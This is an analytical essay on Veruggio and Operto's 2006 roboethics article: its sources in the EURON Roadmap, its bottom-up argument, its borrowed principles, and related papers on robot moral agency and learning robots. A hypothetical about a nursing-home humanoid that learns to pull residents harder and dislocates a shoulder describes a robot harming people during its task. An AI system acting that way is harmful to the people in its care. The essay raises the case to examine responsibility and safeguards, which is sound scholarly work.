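# Veruggio and Operto's 2006 paper on roboethics

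## The authors, the journal issue and the project behind the paper

Roboethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with the design, manufacture and use of robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in the early 2000s. He and Fiorella Operto, a philosopher by training who worked in science communication, described the new field in *Roboethics*, a seven-page article dated December 2006. Their main claims are that roboticists should work out the ethics of their field from within, together with scholars of the humanities and social sciences, and that the result should guide the people who design, make and use robots, leaving aside for now any ethics for the machines themselves.

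Applied ethics deals with practical moral questions in a particular field, such as consent to a medical trial in bioethics. Ethics also includes normative ethics (general theories of right and wrong) and metaethics (the study of what moral values and moral words are). *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), the longer project document from which most of the article comes, lists the same branches. Veruggio's definition of applied ethics there is backwards, since he has people apply circumstances to a theory, but the meaning is clear enough.

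Machine ethics, by contrast, is the study of how to build ethical rules or moral reasoning into machines. If a robot brings medicines to hospital patients, a researcher in machine ethics might ask how to program it to respond when a patient refuses a dose. A roboethicist in Veruggio and Operto's sense would ask whether the maker tested the robot properly, who answers for a wrong dose, and what the hospital may do with the pictures from its cameras. Veruggio and Operto (2010) distinguished the two fields in the interview *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, where Veruggio said that roboethics was not an "ethical chip" in the hardware or "ethical behavior" in the software. In slides from a later talk, Veruggio (2015) reserved a separate name, "Robot's Ethics", for the morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose its own actions.

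### The authors and the word

Veruggio was an engineer at Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in Genoa. He joined it in 1984, founded a robotics department at its naval automation institute in 1989 and ran the department until 2003, according to *The Pransky interview* (2017). He specialised in robots for extreme environments and led the first Italian underwater robotics campaigns in Antarctica. In 2000 he founded the School of Robotics (Scuola di Robotica), a non-profit association in Genoa that uses educational robotics to teach young people and the wider public about the subject.

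Operto co-founded the School, which she gave as her affiliation in the article. She had studied philosophy, helped to start a series of popular science books and worked with the CNR's robotics department to explain its research to the public, according to CITEMOS's *Fiorella Operto* (2017), a short biography written while she was the School's president. She died in 2026, and in *Fiorella Operto (1949-2026)* (2026) euRobotics remembers her chiefly for her work in robotics education. Neither author worked in a philosophy department, which may partly explain why the article reads more like a programme than a philosophical argument.

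Veruggio dates the word "roboethics" to 2002 in the Roadmap and in a 2006 conference paper. The journal article mentions only the name's official launch in 2004. The 2002 date rests on his own testimony, though nothing contradicts it. In the Roadmap, Veruggio also says the name caught on because it recalls "bioethics" and because a thing seems more real to people when it has a name.

The subject was slightly older than the word "roboethics". In 2001 José Maria Galván, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, spoke about the ethical side of technology, which he called "technoethics", at a workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) traces this idea to Galván's collaboration with Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Both men's institutions then joined the School of Robotics in organising the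 First International Symposium on Roboethics.

That symposium took place on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, the house where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. Philosophers, jurists, sociologists and anthropologists met with roboticists, including Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology. The organisers wanted publicity as well as debate. Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), their closing report, describes a press conference in the Italian Senate nine days before the symposium, a telegram from the President of the Republic and coverage on national television.

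The closing round table was probably the most consequential part of the two days. Kazuo Tanie, president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), proposed that the society create a committee on roboethics. Henrik Christensen, the coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), proposed a workshop. The IEEE society set up its technical committee in 2004. The workshop also took place, and EURON funded the project that led to the article.

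### The Atelier and the Roadmap

EURON was a research network within the European Commission's Sixth Framework Programme. One of its main products was a "roadmap" for robotics research, which reviewed the state of the art and set out goals and obstacles for the next 20 years. The School wanted to do something similar for ethics. In 2005 it won EURON funding for a "research atelier" on roboethics, with Sant'Anna and LAAS, a laboratory of the French national research centre, as partners.

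In April 2005 Veruggio expected the Atelier to meet in Rome that October. The participants were to survey the main ethical paradigms of different cultures, religions and faiths, and to define a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines adjusted to each of them. The Atelier actually met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, with more modest aims. In the Roadmap, Veruggio writes that the meeting's purpose was to assess the ethical issues in robotics research and development systematically, to understand the problems better, and to encourage further study across disciplines. He still hoped that the document would be useful in view of cultural and religious differences, but the aims no longer included the Rosetta Stone.

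The organisers chose participants for the one-week workshop by three criteria: earlier activity in technoethics or roboethics, a "cross-cultural attitude", and an interest in applied ethics. They then settled the programme by e-mail. Each participant was to prepare one major contribution on their own area of expertise and a few more on any topics they wanted to discuss. The selection meant that the participants already agreed that robotics had ethical problems worth discussing. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui had observed at Sanremo that some roboticists regarded their work as strictly technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it. The third criterion largely excluded such people, so the Roadmap is poor evidence of what roboticists in general thought in 2006.

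The Atelier led to a 42-page document. Release 1.1 is dated July 2006, has a note restricting its circulation, and lists Veruggio on the cover as the School's coordinator. (His 2015 slides date the Roadmap to 2007, but the text relevant here is already in the July 2006 release.) Veruggio credits the contributions of more than 50 scientists and technologists from the sciences and humanities. This number is not the attendance at the Genoa meeting, since he also drew on papers and discussions from Sanremo and from later meetings in Japan, Barcelona and Pisa, and on exchanges with scholars over the internet. The School kept looking for partners after the workshop. In April, Micheli (2006), in *19.704 on roboethics*, wrote on its behalf to a mailing list for computing in the humanities, offering to exchange ideas and contributions with other institutions.

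### The journal issue

The International Review of Information Ethics devoted its sixth volume, *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), to robots. The guest editors were Jutta Weber, Karsten Weber and Daniela Cerqui. Cerqui is the anthropologist who had classified the attitudes of roboticists at Sanremo, and Veruggio and Operto repeat her classification in their article. The Roadmap names another contributor to the issue, the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, so evidently few people were writing on the subject.

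In their editorial, Capurro, Hausmanninger, Weber and colleagues (2006), in *On IRIE Vol. 6*, remark that robots were entering homes and workplaces while few people had thought about the ethics of it. They ask for reflection at three levels:

1. How people live in a technological environment. Here belong the consequences of robots, the way users handle them, and public policy.
2. How engineers design robots and model the relation between robot and user, for instance as master and slave, caregiver and infant, or owner and pet. The editors want authors to treat these models as open to dispute, and to look at funding and military interest too.
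3. Why people live with robots at all, and which values they are trying to realise through them.

Veruggio and Operto's article belongs mostly to the first level. They touch on the second when they warn that words such as "autonomy" and "learning" do not mean the same thing for humans, animals and machines. They devote much less space to why anyone should want robots.

The table of contents of *Ethics in Robotics*, a 2006 issue of the International Review of Information Ethics, lists the article first after the editorial, on pages 2 to 8. Twelve other contributions follow, on subjects including military robots, robot dogs and Japanese manga. The editors group Veruggio and Operto with Peter Asaro and John Sullins as the writers who give an overview and lay foundations. Asaro writes about what one should want from a robot ethic, and Sullins about when a robot is a moral agent.

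The official publication date is 1 December 2006, but the issue did not go online until the following spring. On 3 May 2007 Rafael Capurro, one of the journal's editors, announced that it was "finally online", in a message that Menou (2007), in *IRIE 06 on Ethics in Robotics*, forwarded to another mailing list. Capurro blamed the delay on technical and "human" causes and a large number of papers worth publishing. The editorial describes one technical problem, a spam filter that had blocked some submissions as sexually discriminatory without alerting anyone. The editors wondered who would have been responsible if they had not noticed.

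### What the article contains and where its text comes from

After an abstract and a short introduction, Veruggio and Operto ask what kind of discipline robotics is and set out four rival views of what a robot is, from mere machine to new species. They then describe the birth of roboethics, Cerqui's three attitudes and the disciplines that should take part, and give a brief account of EURON and the Atelier. The last and longest part presents the Roadmap. It covers the Roadmap's scope, target and method, the problems it shares with computer and information ethics, and the precautionary principle (the rule that a threat of serious harm justifies protective measures before science has fully established cause and effect). The paper ends with the Roadmap's classification of robots and has no conclusion.

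Almost every part of the article has a counterpart in Release 1.1 of the Roadmap, and Veruggio and Operto took whole paragraphs from it with light changes.

| Part of the article | Sections of the Roadmap with matching text | Main differences in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1.1 | Adds growth figures for robotics; omits the opening on the troubled history of nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science |
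| Robotics and Ethics | 6.1 to 6.3 | Omits the text of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics |
| The Birth of Roboethics | 6.4 to 6.6 | Omits the date 2002 |
| The EURON Roboethics Atelier | 1.2 to 1.4 | Omits the side meetings at the Atelier |
| The Roboethics Roadmap | 1.5, 2.3, 2.4 and the opening of 7 | "More than 50" contributors become "many" |

Veruggio and Operto cite the Roadmap in their references but don't tell the reader that they are reproducing it. In the middle of the article, they still write about what "this Roadmap" aims to do, as if the reader were holding the longer document. The Roadmap quotes Tamburrini as saying that precaution should not paralyse science and technology, but the article presents this as something "we believe".

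Veruggio published a third version, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, under his name alone, as a paper for the IEEE's 2006 conference on humanoid robots. He uses nearly the same text, adds the Roadmap's chapter on humanoids, and thanks Operto for her contribution. Because the three texts overlap and carry different names, it is impossible to tell which sentences in the article are hers. The article omits the Roadmap's entries on particular kinds of robots and its long chapters on codes of conduct, international declarations and organisations.

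Veruggio and Operto write that the Roadmap is not a survey of the state of the art, because robotics is still taking shape and bodies such as the International Federation of Robotics are already mapping it. They also say it is not a list of questions and answers, because they think there are no easy answers. It is not a declaration of principles either, because the people who met in Genoa were not an institutional committee with the right to issue one.

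The third disclaimer seems slightly at odds with the Roadmap, where Veruggio lists 13 "principles to be followed in Roboethics", from human dignity and informed consent to responsibility towards the biosphere. The article omits this list. The best explanation is probably Operto's remark in the 2010 interview that roboethics takes its principles from guidelines that other branches of applied ethics have already adopted. On that reading, the Atelier borrowed principles and declared none of its own. Others in the field had been more willing to make a declaration. In February 2004, a month after Sanremo, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration, promising that the next generation of robots would live alongside people as partners and help bring about a safe and peaceful society.

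## Why the ethics of robotics should begin with roboticists and other disciplines

Veruggio and Operto use "bottom-up" in their title but not in the text. They most likely mean an ethics that people active in robotics develop themselves and revise as the field grows, instead of taking it from an outside authority. They come closest to saying so when they invite everyone with a stake in robotics to help build the Roadmap, and call this "a grassroots science experimental case".

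"Bottom-up" already had another meaning in machine ethics. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach used the term in a 2005 article, and Wallach and Allen made it better known with their book *Moral Machines* (2009). For them, a top-down designer picks an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and programs a machine to follow it. A bottom-up designer has the machine acquire its morality from experience, through learning or artificial evolution. In Veruggio and Operto's sense, the learners are human beings. A group of roboticists could work bottom-up in this sense and decide that every care robot must obey a fixed list of rules, but Wallach and Allen would call the resulting robot top-down.

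Veruggio and Operto never set out their reasons as a single argument. Pieced together from the article, the Roadmap and two later texts, it seems to go like this:

1. Robots will soon live and work among people. (Stated in the article.)
2. Robotics could then face the public scrutiny that nuclear physics and bioengineering have met, so it is better to work out its ethics before "grievous events" force people to. (Stated.)
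3. Roboticists know what is technically foreseeable and bear responsibility for what they build. (The article mentions only that they feel responsible. Veruggio gives the full version elsewhere.)
4. Words such as "autonomy", "learning" and "consciousness" mean different things for humans, animals and machines, so roboticists need other disciplines. (Stated about robotics, and only implied about its ethics.)
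5. Values differ between cultures, so the result must stay open to revision. (Both halves are in the article, but the "so" is inferred.)

The conclusion, also inferred, is that roboticists should begin the ethics of robotics now, together with other disciplines, and keep revising it.

### Starting before the accidents

The evidence that robots would soon enter people's homes is weak. Veruggio and Operto cite double-digit growth in many branches of robotics, but the Roadmap's figure of a 17% rise in sales from 2003 to 2004 comes from its section on industrial robots, which mostly worked in factories behind safety fences. The argument doesn't depend on robots becoming common in homes, though, because a few thousand in hospitals would be enough to raise the question of who is responsible for the harm they do.

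Veruggio (2006) begins *Roboethics Roadmap* with nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science, three fields that had to face ethical questions under pressure from "dramatic and troubling events" or public concern. He writes that in many countries a shocked public wanted to halt the research or strictly control it. Veruggio and Operto don't separate the fear that robots will hurt people from the fear that the public will turn against robotics. Early ethical work might help with both, protecting the public from the first and roboticists from the second.

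Later in the Roadmap, Veruggio remarks that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet met practical ethical cases or dramatic situations. That's not quite right, since an industrial robot killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. The lack of cases also creates a difficulty for a bottom-up method, because building an ethics from practice requires cases, and the point of starting early is to start while there are few. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), arguing that the effects of a technology are hard to predict while it is young and easy to change, and that by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Veruggio and Operto deal with this by looking only about ten years ahead and reasoning from the current state of the art. This is sensible, though it makes them depend heavily on whoever can say what the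 state of the art is.

Bioengineering also offers a more encouraging precedent, which Veruggio and Operto don't use. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone, which shows that scientists can start early. But the biologists kept mostly to laboratory safety and left aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, which suggests that experts who start a debate can also limit what it covers.

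### What roboticists know, and what they don't

In a short article for The Engineer, probably from 2007, Veruggio wrote that the scientists and technicians who "understand the technology" are responsible for facing the new problems. He went further in Veruggio and Operto's 2010 interview, saying that the robotics community had to become "the author of its own destiny" and define the ethical, legal and social aspects of its work, in collaboration with philosophers, lawyers and other scholars. He didn't want roboticists to delegate moral reflection to others. He also wanted people outside the field to keep up with its real developments, so that they would argue from facts and not from legends.

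The point about knowledge is partly right. A legislator may not realise that a robot that learns can behave in ways its designers did not predict, or know whether a recorder like an aircraft's black box could capture what went wrong. But a roboticist who knows how a robot works may not know how it will affect a lonely child. Roboticists are also not always sober about their own machines. In the same interview, Veruggio complains that they often spread the legends themselves, out of narcissism or because it is fashionable to be a philosopher. He and Operto did a little of this in 2006, when they called robots "the first alien intelligence" humanity would ever meet.

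Responsibility is harder. Cerqui's classification of roboticists has three attitudes:

- Some are not interested in ethics, because they see their work as purely technical.
- Some are interested in short-term questions. They ask whether an application is good or bad by the values and conventions of their society, for example whether it helps elderly people.
- Some are interested in long-term, global questions. They worry about the gap between rich and poor countries, and wonder whether the rich ones should develop robotics differently so as to be more useful to the rest.

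Roboticists with the first attitude have the technical knowledge that Veruggio values but don't want to use it for ethics. He could reply that they are responsible whether they feel it or not, and he would probably be right. But then the ethics would come only from the other two groups, who already care about it and would write rather different versions. Someone concerned with the global distribution of technology might ask whether a rich country should be building companion robots at all, while someone checking that the robot treats its owner well would hardly consider that question. Veruggio and Operto don't say how large the three groups are or how to settle disagreements between them.

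### Fourteen disciplines and an "open work"

Veruggio and Operto name 14 fields that should take part: robotics, computer science, artificial intelligence, philosophy, ethics, theology, biology, physiology, cognitive science, neuroscience, law, sociology, psychology and industrial design. They expect new university courses and specialities to follow, as happened with forensic medicine. The list omits economics and political science, although they count the effects of technology on the distribution of wealth and power among the problems to consider. Anthropology is missing too, although they take their account of roboticists' attitudes from an anthropologist.

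Veruggio and Operto's best reason for involving so many fields is the confusion over words. In robotics, for example, "autonomy" means that a machine can operate without constant human control, while in medical ethics it means a patient's right to make their own decisions. Veruggio uses it both ways in the Roadmap. In 2010 he proposed a notation to keep human and robot meanings apart, in which humans have intelligence and robots have "intelligence*". Without it, he thought, people would reason like someone who sees a thing with four legs and concludes that it is a dog. The star marks a difference in meaning but doesn't explain it, so roboticists need philosophers and psychologists to work out how intelligence* differs from intelligence.

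Veruggio and Operto's last step is a contrast between cultures. They say that European literature is full of automata that rebel, whereas machines in Japanese mythology are always friendly, but they cite no source for this sweeping claim. In 2010 Veruggio added that cultures also differ over privacy, the body, and the boundary between natural and artificial. He said that only a long international debate could produce rules that most cultures would accept.

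Veruggio and Operto therefore choose a method they call an "Open Work", a directory of topics and issues that others can correct and extend. This modest format suits a young field. Changes in the technology are a better reason for revision than cultural differences, and Veruggio and Operto do say that future events will shape the document. If two societies disagree about privacy, they may need different rules or a compromise, but neither has to be provisional.

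### Who takes part

Veruggio and Operto want eight kinds of institution to help: parliaments, academic institutions, research laboratories, public ethics committees, professional orders, industry, educational systems and the mass media. None of them specifically represents patients, old people or workers who might lose their jobs. The organisers also selected the participants in the Atelier. The Roadmap's final recommendations include popular discussion to "increase public awareness", which would inform the public but give it little say in decisions.

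This matters more because roboticists have an obvious interest in robotics going ahead, and it shows in their work on roboethics. In The Engineer, and again in 2010, Veruggio defined roboethics as aiming both to encourage the development of robotics for the benefit of society and to prevent its misuse. An ethics with that aim is unlikely to conclude that people would be better off without some kind of robot. The Roadmap also recommends that schools include robotics in their programmes, which is the School of Robotics' own line of work. The recommendation may be good, but somebody else should have made it.

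Self-interest doesn't explain everything, however. Military research was a major source of money for robotics, but Veruggio said in 2010 that giving a robot a "license to kill" was too grave a decision for any nation or community to make alone, and that would include the community of roboticists.

In the same interview, he answers the general worry by saying that nobody can stay neutral: "Abstention ultimately ends up favoring the strongest". He argues that economic and political forces drive robotics, rather than some abstract law of technical progress, and that if roboticists keep quiet, multinational corporations will choose its direction. This is a strong argument against silence, but it applies equally to nurses, trade unions and everyone else who might prefer a different direction, so it gives roboticists no special claim to lead. Many roboticists also work for those corporations or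 depend on their money.

Veruggio and Operto later supported a more open approach. In 2012, they and three researchers at the University of British Columbia, AJung Moon, Ergun Calisgan and Machiel Van der Loos, proposed an online community for discussing and sharing work on robot ethics. The Open Roboethics initiative formed around this idea and later polled the public. One 2014 poll concerned a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or a child in the road. Far more respondents wanted the passenger or lawmakers to make this decision than wanted the manufacturer to. The respondents were self-selected readers of a robotics website, so the result is only suggestive. Still, people can want engineers to explain the options but not to choose between them.

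Putting an ethicist inside a robotics project is another way to widen participation. Jesse de Pagter (2023) took this role in an Austrian project to "democratize" collaborative robots, robotic arms that can work safely next to people. The project ran workshops in a factory training centre and in a makerspace, which is a shared workshop open to hobbyists and artists. De Pagter took part, observed and talked with the team. The case is relevant to Veruggio and Operto's proposal in several ways, although it did not test the proposal and the evidence is one person's account of one well-meaning project.

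Unlike Cerqui's first group, the team's members knew the controversies about robots well and cared about them. But they had settled most of the project's values before de Pagter arrived, which left little for an ethicist to add. De Pagter also found it mostly out of place to raise problems that had not yet materialised, because the team was looking for ways to reach its objectives. This gives less reason to hope that cooperation with roboticists will bring problems to light before the grievous events.

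One member of the project had wanted "democratization" to open up the question of who decides on a robot's design. The emphasis later moved towards teaching people to use the robots and feel comfortable with them. De Pagter still favours working from within, but thinks a detached, confrontational ethics is likely to work better where basic human rights are at stake and companies are about to deploy a technology on a massive scale. If so, an ethics that begins with roboticists works best where the stakes are moderate and the roboticists are already sympathetic.

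### Whose principles?

The Roadmap's values, too, were largely in place before the Atelier met. Its 13 principles come almost entirely from the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in October 2005. The article headings in ten Have and Jean (2009), in *The UNESCO Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, a commentary on the declaration, make the comparison easy. Eight of the 13 principles match a heading word for word, among them "benefit and harm" and "solidarity and cooperation". The other five are close:

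| Principle in the Roadmap | Heading in UNESCO's declaration |
|---|---|
| Informed Consent | Consent |
| Privacy | Privacy and confidentiality |
| Confidentiality | Privacy and confidentiality |
| Social Responsibility | Social responsibility and health |
| Responsibility towards the Biosphere | Protection of the environment, the biosphere and biodiversity |

Veruggio cites the declaration elsewhere in the Roadmap, but not as the source of this list. He may have worked from a draft. In his speech *The UNESCO Bioethics Declaration*, Michael Kirby (2005), the Australian judge who chaired the drafting group, uses the phrase "responsibility towards the biosphere" for one of the draft's ideas.

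The Roadmap has no counterpart to three of the final declaration's principles, which cover people without the capacity to consent, human vulnerability and personal integrity, and future generations. The first two are principles one would want for robots that look after small children or people with dementia. The participants would hardly have missed those two if they had derived their principles from the robots they were discussing.

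The Atelier was also probably not the more "grassroots" of the two processes. According to Kirby, UNESCO's committee spent a year publishing its drafts online and taking comments from governments, organisations and individuals. He was praising his own group's work, but a week's meeting of selected experts is unlikely to have been as open.

In the article, Veruggio and Operto instead borrow a code from information ethics known as PAPA, for privacy, accuracy, property and access, with a set of questions under each heading. The management scholar Richard Mason published these questions in 1986, and Veruggio and Operto reproduce them almost verbatim without naming him. The questions are useful for a robot that collects data. But none of them concerns a robot's ability to physically harm people, which is the most obvious difference between a robot and a database. The Roadmap follows the questions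 with a passage on engineering ethics, including the duty to put public safety first, but Veruggio and Operto left that passage out of the article.

Veruggio and Operto keep the precautionary principle, in the wording of the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998. UNESCO's drafters had considered this principle and avoided it. According to Kirby, some states feared that it would restrict science unnecessarily, and it had become divisive, so the drafters wrote about assessing and managing risks instead. That makes it a strange choice for an ethics that different cultures are supposed to share, and Veruggio and Operto don't defend it. They also don't explain how to tell when precaution would start to paralyse science. Suppose psychologists suspect, without proof, that a robot playmate makes children withdraw from their friends. The principle favours doing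 something, but it doesn't help to choose between a warning label, an age limit and a ban.

Veruggio and Operto are also wrong to say that informed consent, non-discrimination and data protection "derive" from the precautionary principle. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when scientists understand every risk of the operation.

Operto acknowledged in 2010 that roboethics had borrowed its principles from other fields, and Veruggio had already written in The Engineer that the first guidelines could "simply apply" such principles. There is nothing wrong with this, since a new field hardly needs its own theory of human dignity. But it means that only their application can be bottom-up, which means finding the problems, deciding what the principles require of a particular machine, and revising the answer as machines change.

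In 2010 Veruggio described a procedure of this kind, which he credited to Guglielmo Tamburrini, Rafael Capurro and others. They chose cases such as surgical robots and robots that learn. For each case, they analysed the technical risks and how predictable the robot was. They then set out the relevant human rights and the cultural assumptions of European societies, and checked the issues against existing regulations. The technical analysis requires roboticists, but they have no special authority over the other steps.

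The Roadmap also has some results of this sort. For humanoid robots, Veruggio recommends that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they can't guarantee that it will behave correctly, that robots record what they do, and that each have an identification number. A bioethicist would probably not have come up with these recommendations. They are the best evidence that an ethics worked out by roboticists can add something, but the article contains none of them. Apart from a few questions about robots connected to the nervous system, such as when repairing a lost ability becomes enhancement, the article presents the borrowed principles and very little of what the roboticists worked out themselves.

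## An ethics for designers and users, not for the robot

Whether an ethics of robotics should be about people or about robots depends partly on what a robot is. Veruggio and Operto report four views without choosing one:

1. Robots are nothing but machines. They will never have consciousness, free will or more autonomy than their designers gave them, so roboethics is a kind of engineering ethics.
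2. Robots have an ethical dimension. Galván, the theologian who spoke on technoethics in Tokyo, holds that technology, like language, is one of the things that distinguish humans from animals. Humanoid robots are symbolic devices that people make to extend their own powers and to do good.
3. Robots are moral agents. For the philosopher Luciano Floridi, anything that can act for good or evil is a moral agent, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. Robots can also be moral patients, meaning that others can do them good or evil.
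4. Robots are a new species. The futurist J. Storrs Hall expects machines with consciences that surpass humans morally as well as intellectually, and thinks people will be better for having created them.

These views address different questions, so not all of them conflict. Storrs Hall and the people who see robots as mere machines disagree about what robots will become. Floridi mostly proposes a way to use the term "moral agent", and Galván explains why humans build robots. Someone could believe that robots will always be machines and still agree with Floridi that a machine does evil, in his thin sense, when it gives a patient the wrong drug.

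Veruggio made his own opinion clearer in Veruggio and Operto's 2010 interview, where he attacked what he called the "Pinocchio principle", the idea that a robot which copies human functions better and better will eventually become human. He said that human nature also comes from relationships and from having a human body, so even a robot with humanlike symbolic abilities would belong to a different species. This is a good argument against the Pinocchio principle, but it doesn't refute Storrs Hall, who also expects robots to be a different species.

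### Ten years ahead, and only people

In the Roadmap, Veruggio asks whether roboethics is "the ethics of robots or the ethics of robotic scientists". He and Operto don't pose the question in the article, but they answer it by considering only what they can foresee within about a decade and only the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots.

Veruggio and Operto call it premature to discuss consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity in robots. They therefore don't examine whether people would be treating robots as slaves, or whether robots deserve the respect owed to human workers. They consider other problems more urgent, such as the use of military robots against populations that have none, terrorism, and implants that repair or enhance the body. They also think that nobody can successfully put an artificial ethics into robots' control systems until roboethics is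 established in society.

In 2010 Veruggio gave another reason, that human rights for everyone on earth should come before any discussion of robot rights. This argument is too broad, because it would also mean that it is still too early for laws against cruelty to animals. Urgency is a better reason, since a week-long workshop can't cover everything and armed robots were a more pressing matter in 2006 than the welfare of robots.

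Veruggio and Operto say that they focus on people "for the same reasons" that they look only ten years ahead. This conflates the question of robot rights with the question of which rules robots should follow. If conscious robots are a long way off, robot rights can wait. But a robot can follow a rule about which patient to serve first without being conscious, so somebody already has to decide which rules to build into it.

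### Humanoids and robot soldiers

The Roadmap's entry on humanoid robots shows the focus on people in practice. Veruggio starts from the fact that a humanoid has to learn about its surroundings, including which things in them are people, and about its own behaviour, partly by trial and error. It also has to evaluate its own actions. Even without a mind, a robot that does all this has some autonomy "in the engineering meaning" of the word, so its designers can't always predict what it will do.

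Suppose that a humanoid in a nursing home learns that residents get out of bed faster when it pulls harder on their arms, and one day it dislocates a shoulder. One could ask whether the robot did something wrong. The Roadmap's recommendations lead to more useful questions:

- Could the operator have limited the robot's autonomy once its correct behaviour was no longer guaranteed?
- Does a log, like an aircraft's black box, show what the robot did?
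- Does a serial number, like a car's, show which robot it was?
- Did the maker install hardware and software keys to stop other people from tampering with it?

Each of these measures makes someone responsible for acting before an accident happens. Veruggio also proposes encrypting the sensitive data that a robot needs or collects, and wants working groups within standards committees to study international rules for all of these measures.

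He doesn't fully deal with one problem on his own list, the reliability of the robot's "internal evaluation systems". An operator can step in when correct behaviour is not guaranteed, but somebody first has to decide what correct behaviour is, including how hard a robot may pull on the arm of a resident who doesn't want to get up. That decision has to be built into the robot, so even this example needs some of the ethics that the Roadmap sets aside.

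The military entry covers intelligent weapons, robot soldiers and human soldiers with exoskeletons. Veruggio lists "Unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans" among the benefits but gives no argument for it. Presumably he means that a robot won't shoot civilians out of fear or revenge. Ronald Arkin, one of the roboticists at Sanremo, later defended this idea at book length. Whether a robot would behave more ethically than a human depends on what rules it follows and how well it applies them, so Veruggio can't count ethical behaviour as an advantage of robots while leaving the ethics of robots for later.

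He does list reasons for doubt. Robots may be unable to handle the complexity of a battlefield, machine learning makes them unpredictable, and it is unclear who would be liable for their crimes. But his recommendations are surprisingly mild: public debate, more critical thinking among roboticists in military programmes, and working groups on compliance with international regulations. He recommends the black box and the limits on autonomy for commercial robots, in the humanoid entry. The military entry has no similar measures, although Veruggio and Operto name military robots as one of the urgent problems that justified their focus.

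By 2010 Veruggio took a firmer position, saying that in civilised societies only humans may decide the fate of other humans, and that robots could not tell enemies from bystanders as well as people can. He also wanted a chapter on robots added to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

### Three other papers in the same issue

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, argues that robot ethics has three parts: how people act through robots, how robots should act, and how people and robots should treat each other. He wants one framework for all three because he sees them as aspects of the single problem of how to distribute responsibility in a system of people and machines.

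Asaro's example is a robot that dispenses drugs in a hospital. Normally it could serve patients in the order they arrive, but if a drug runs low during an epidemic, the hospital may want it to compare their needs. Reasonable people disagree about what is fair, and whoever programs the robot enforces one answer. Asaro also notes that institutional rules protect the people who apply them, because they can say they were only following policy. He wants the public to be able to challenge the policies programmed into robots and to hold institutions and makers accountable for them.

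Veruggio and Operto could reply that a designer chooses the rule, so the choice already belongs to human ethics. They would be right, but they would also concede most of Asaro's point, because a designer can't choose well without some view of how the robot ought to behave, and their article doesn't offer one.

Otherwise, Asaro is closer to Veruggio and Operto than his three-part scheme suggests. He describes a continuum from amoral tools, such as guns and cars, through robots that follow built-in ethical rules and robots that learn new ones, to full moral agents with rights and responsibilities. He thinks full moral agents will be hard to build for the foreseeable future, and he warns that calling robots moral agents too early would help people avoid responsibility for what they do through them. He would start from legal liability, since courts can assign responsibility without an agreed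 moral theory.

John Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, disagrees with Veruggio and Operto more directly. He argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person, provided that it meets three conditions:

- It is autonomous in the engineer's sense, so that nobody controls it directly.
- Its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm.
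- Its behaviour makes sense only if it has a responsibility to someone, as a nurse has to a patient.

For Sullins, the robot's intentions and beliefs need not be real. Following Floridi and his co-author J. W. Sanders, he considers only how the robot appears at a reasonable "level of abstraction", meaning the amount of detail an observer takes into account. At a low enough level, even a human being is just a body with moving parts. He compares robots to guide dogs, which people train for a purpose but, unlike a hammer, also praise in their own right.

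Sullins also answers the objection that robots lack free will. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord had a robot called PERI that either held on to a globe or dropped it. He argued that PERI was not a moral agent because its program, or a random factor in it, determined what it did. Sullins replies that upbringing and brain chemistry shape humans in much the same way, so a test this strict might exclude humans too.

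This is a fair reply, but he is less convincing when he says that robots which meet his conditions will have rights. If a robot nurse's concern for its patients may be merely apparent, nothing can go well or badly for the robot as far as anyone knows, and it is hard to see what its rights would protect. He admits that such a nurse was "not something that is currently on offer", though he considers even the modest robots of 2006 moral agents "of a sort". He recommends treating less capable robots in police work and war like guard dogs, with most of the blame going to owners and operators. His practical advice is therefore nearly the same as Veruggio and Operto's for the decade they had in mind.

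In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) take up the problem of unpredictable robots by asking whether a manufacturer could guarantee what a learning robot will do. They look for an answer in the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. In this theory, a program learns a rule successfully if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its version of the rule is wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases. Both δ and ε can be as small as one likes, and the program may use only a reasonable amount of computation.

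Marino and Tamburrini explain why this often can't be printed in a user manual. No program can learn certain simple kinds of rule in this way. The theory also makes assumptions that real training may not satisfy, such as that the examples contain no errors. And it limits how often the robot goes wrong but not how badly. A robot might lift 99 patients safely and seriously injure the hundredth. Tests don't remove the difficulty, because a good result is only reassuring if the test cases resemble the ones the robot will meet later. They think justifying that assumption is as hard as the philosophical problem of induction, which is how past cases can justify conclusions about new ones.

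Andreas Matthias had drawn a drastic conclusion from such limits in 2004:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do.
2. So none of them fully controls the consequences.
3. People are responsible only for what they control.
4. So nobody is responsible for the damage, and there is a "responsibility gap".

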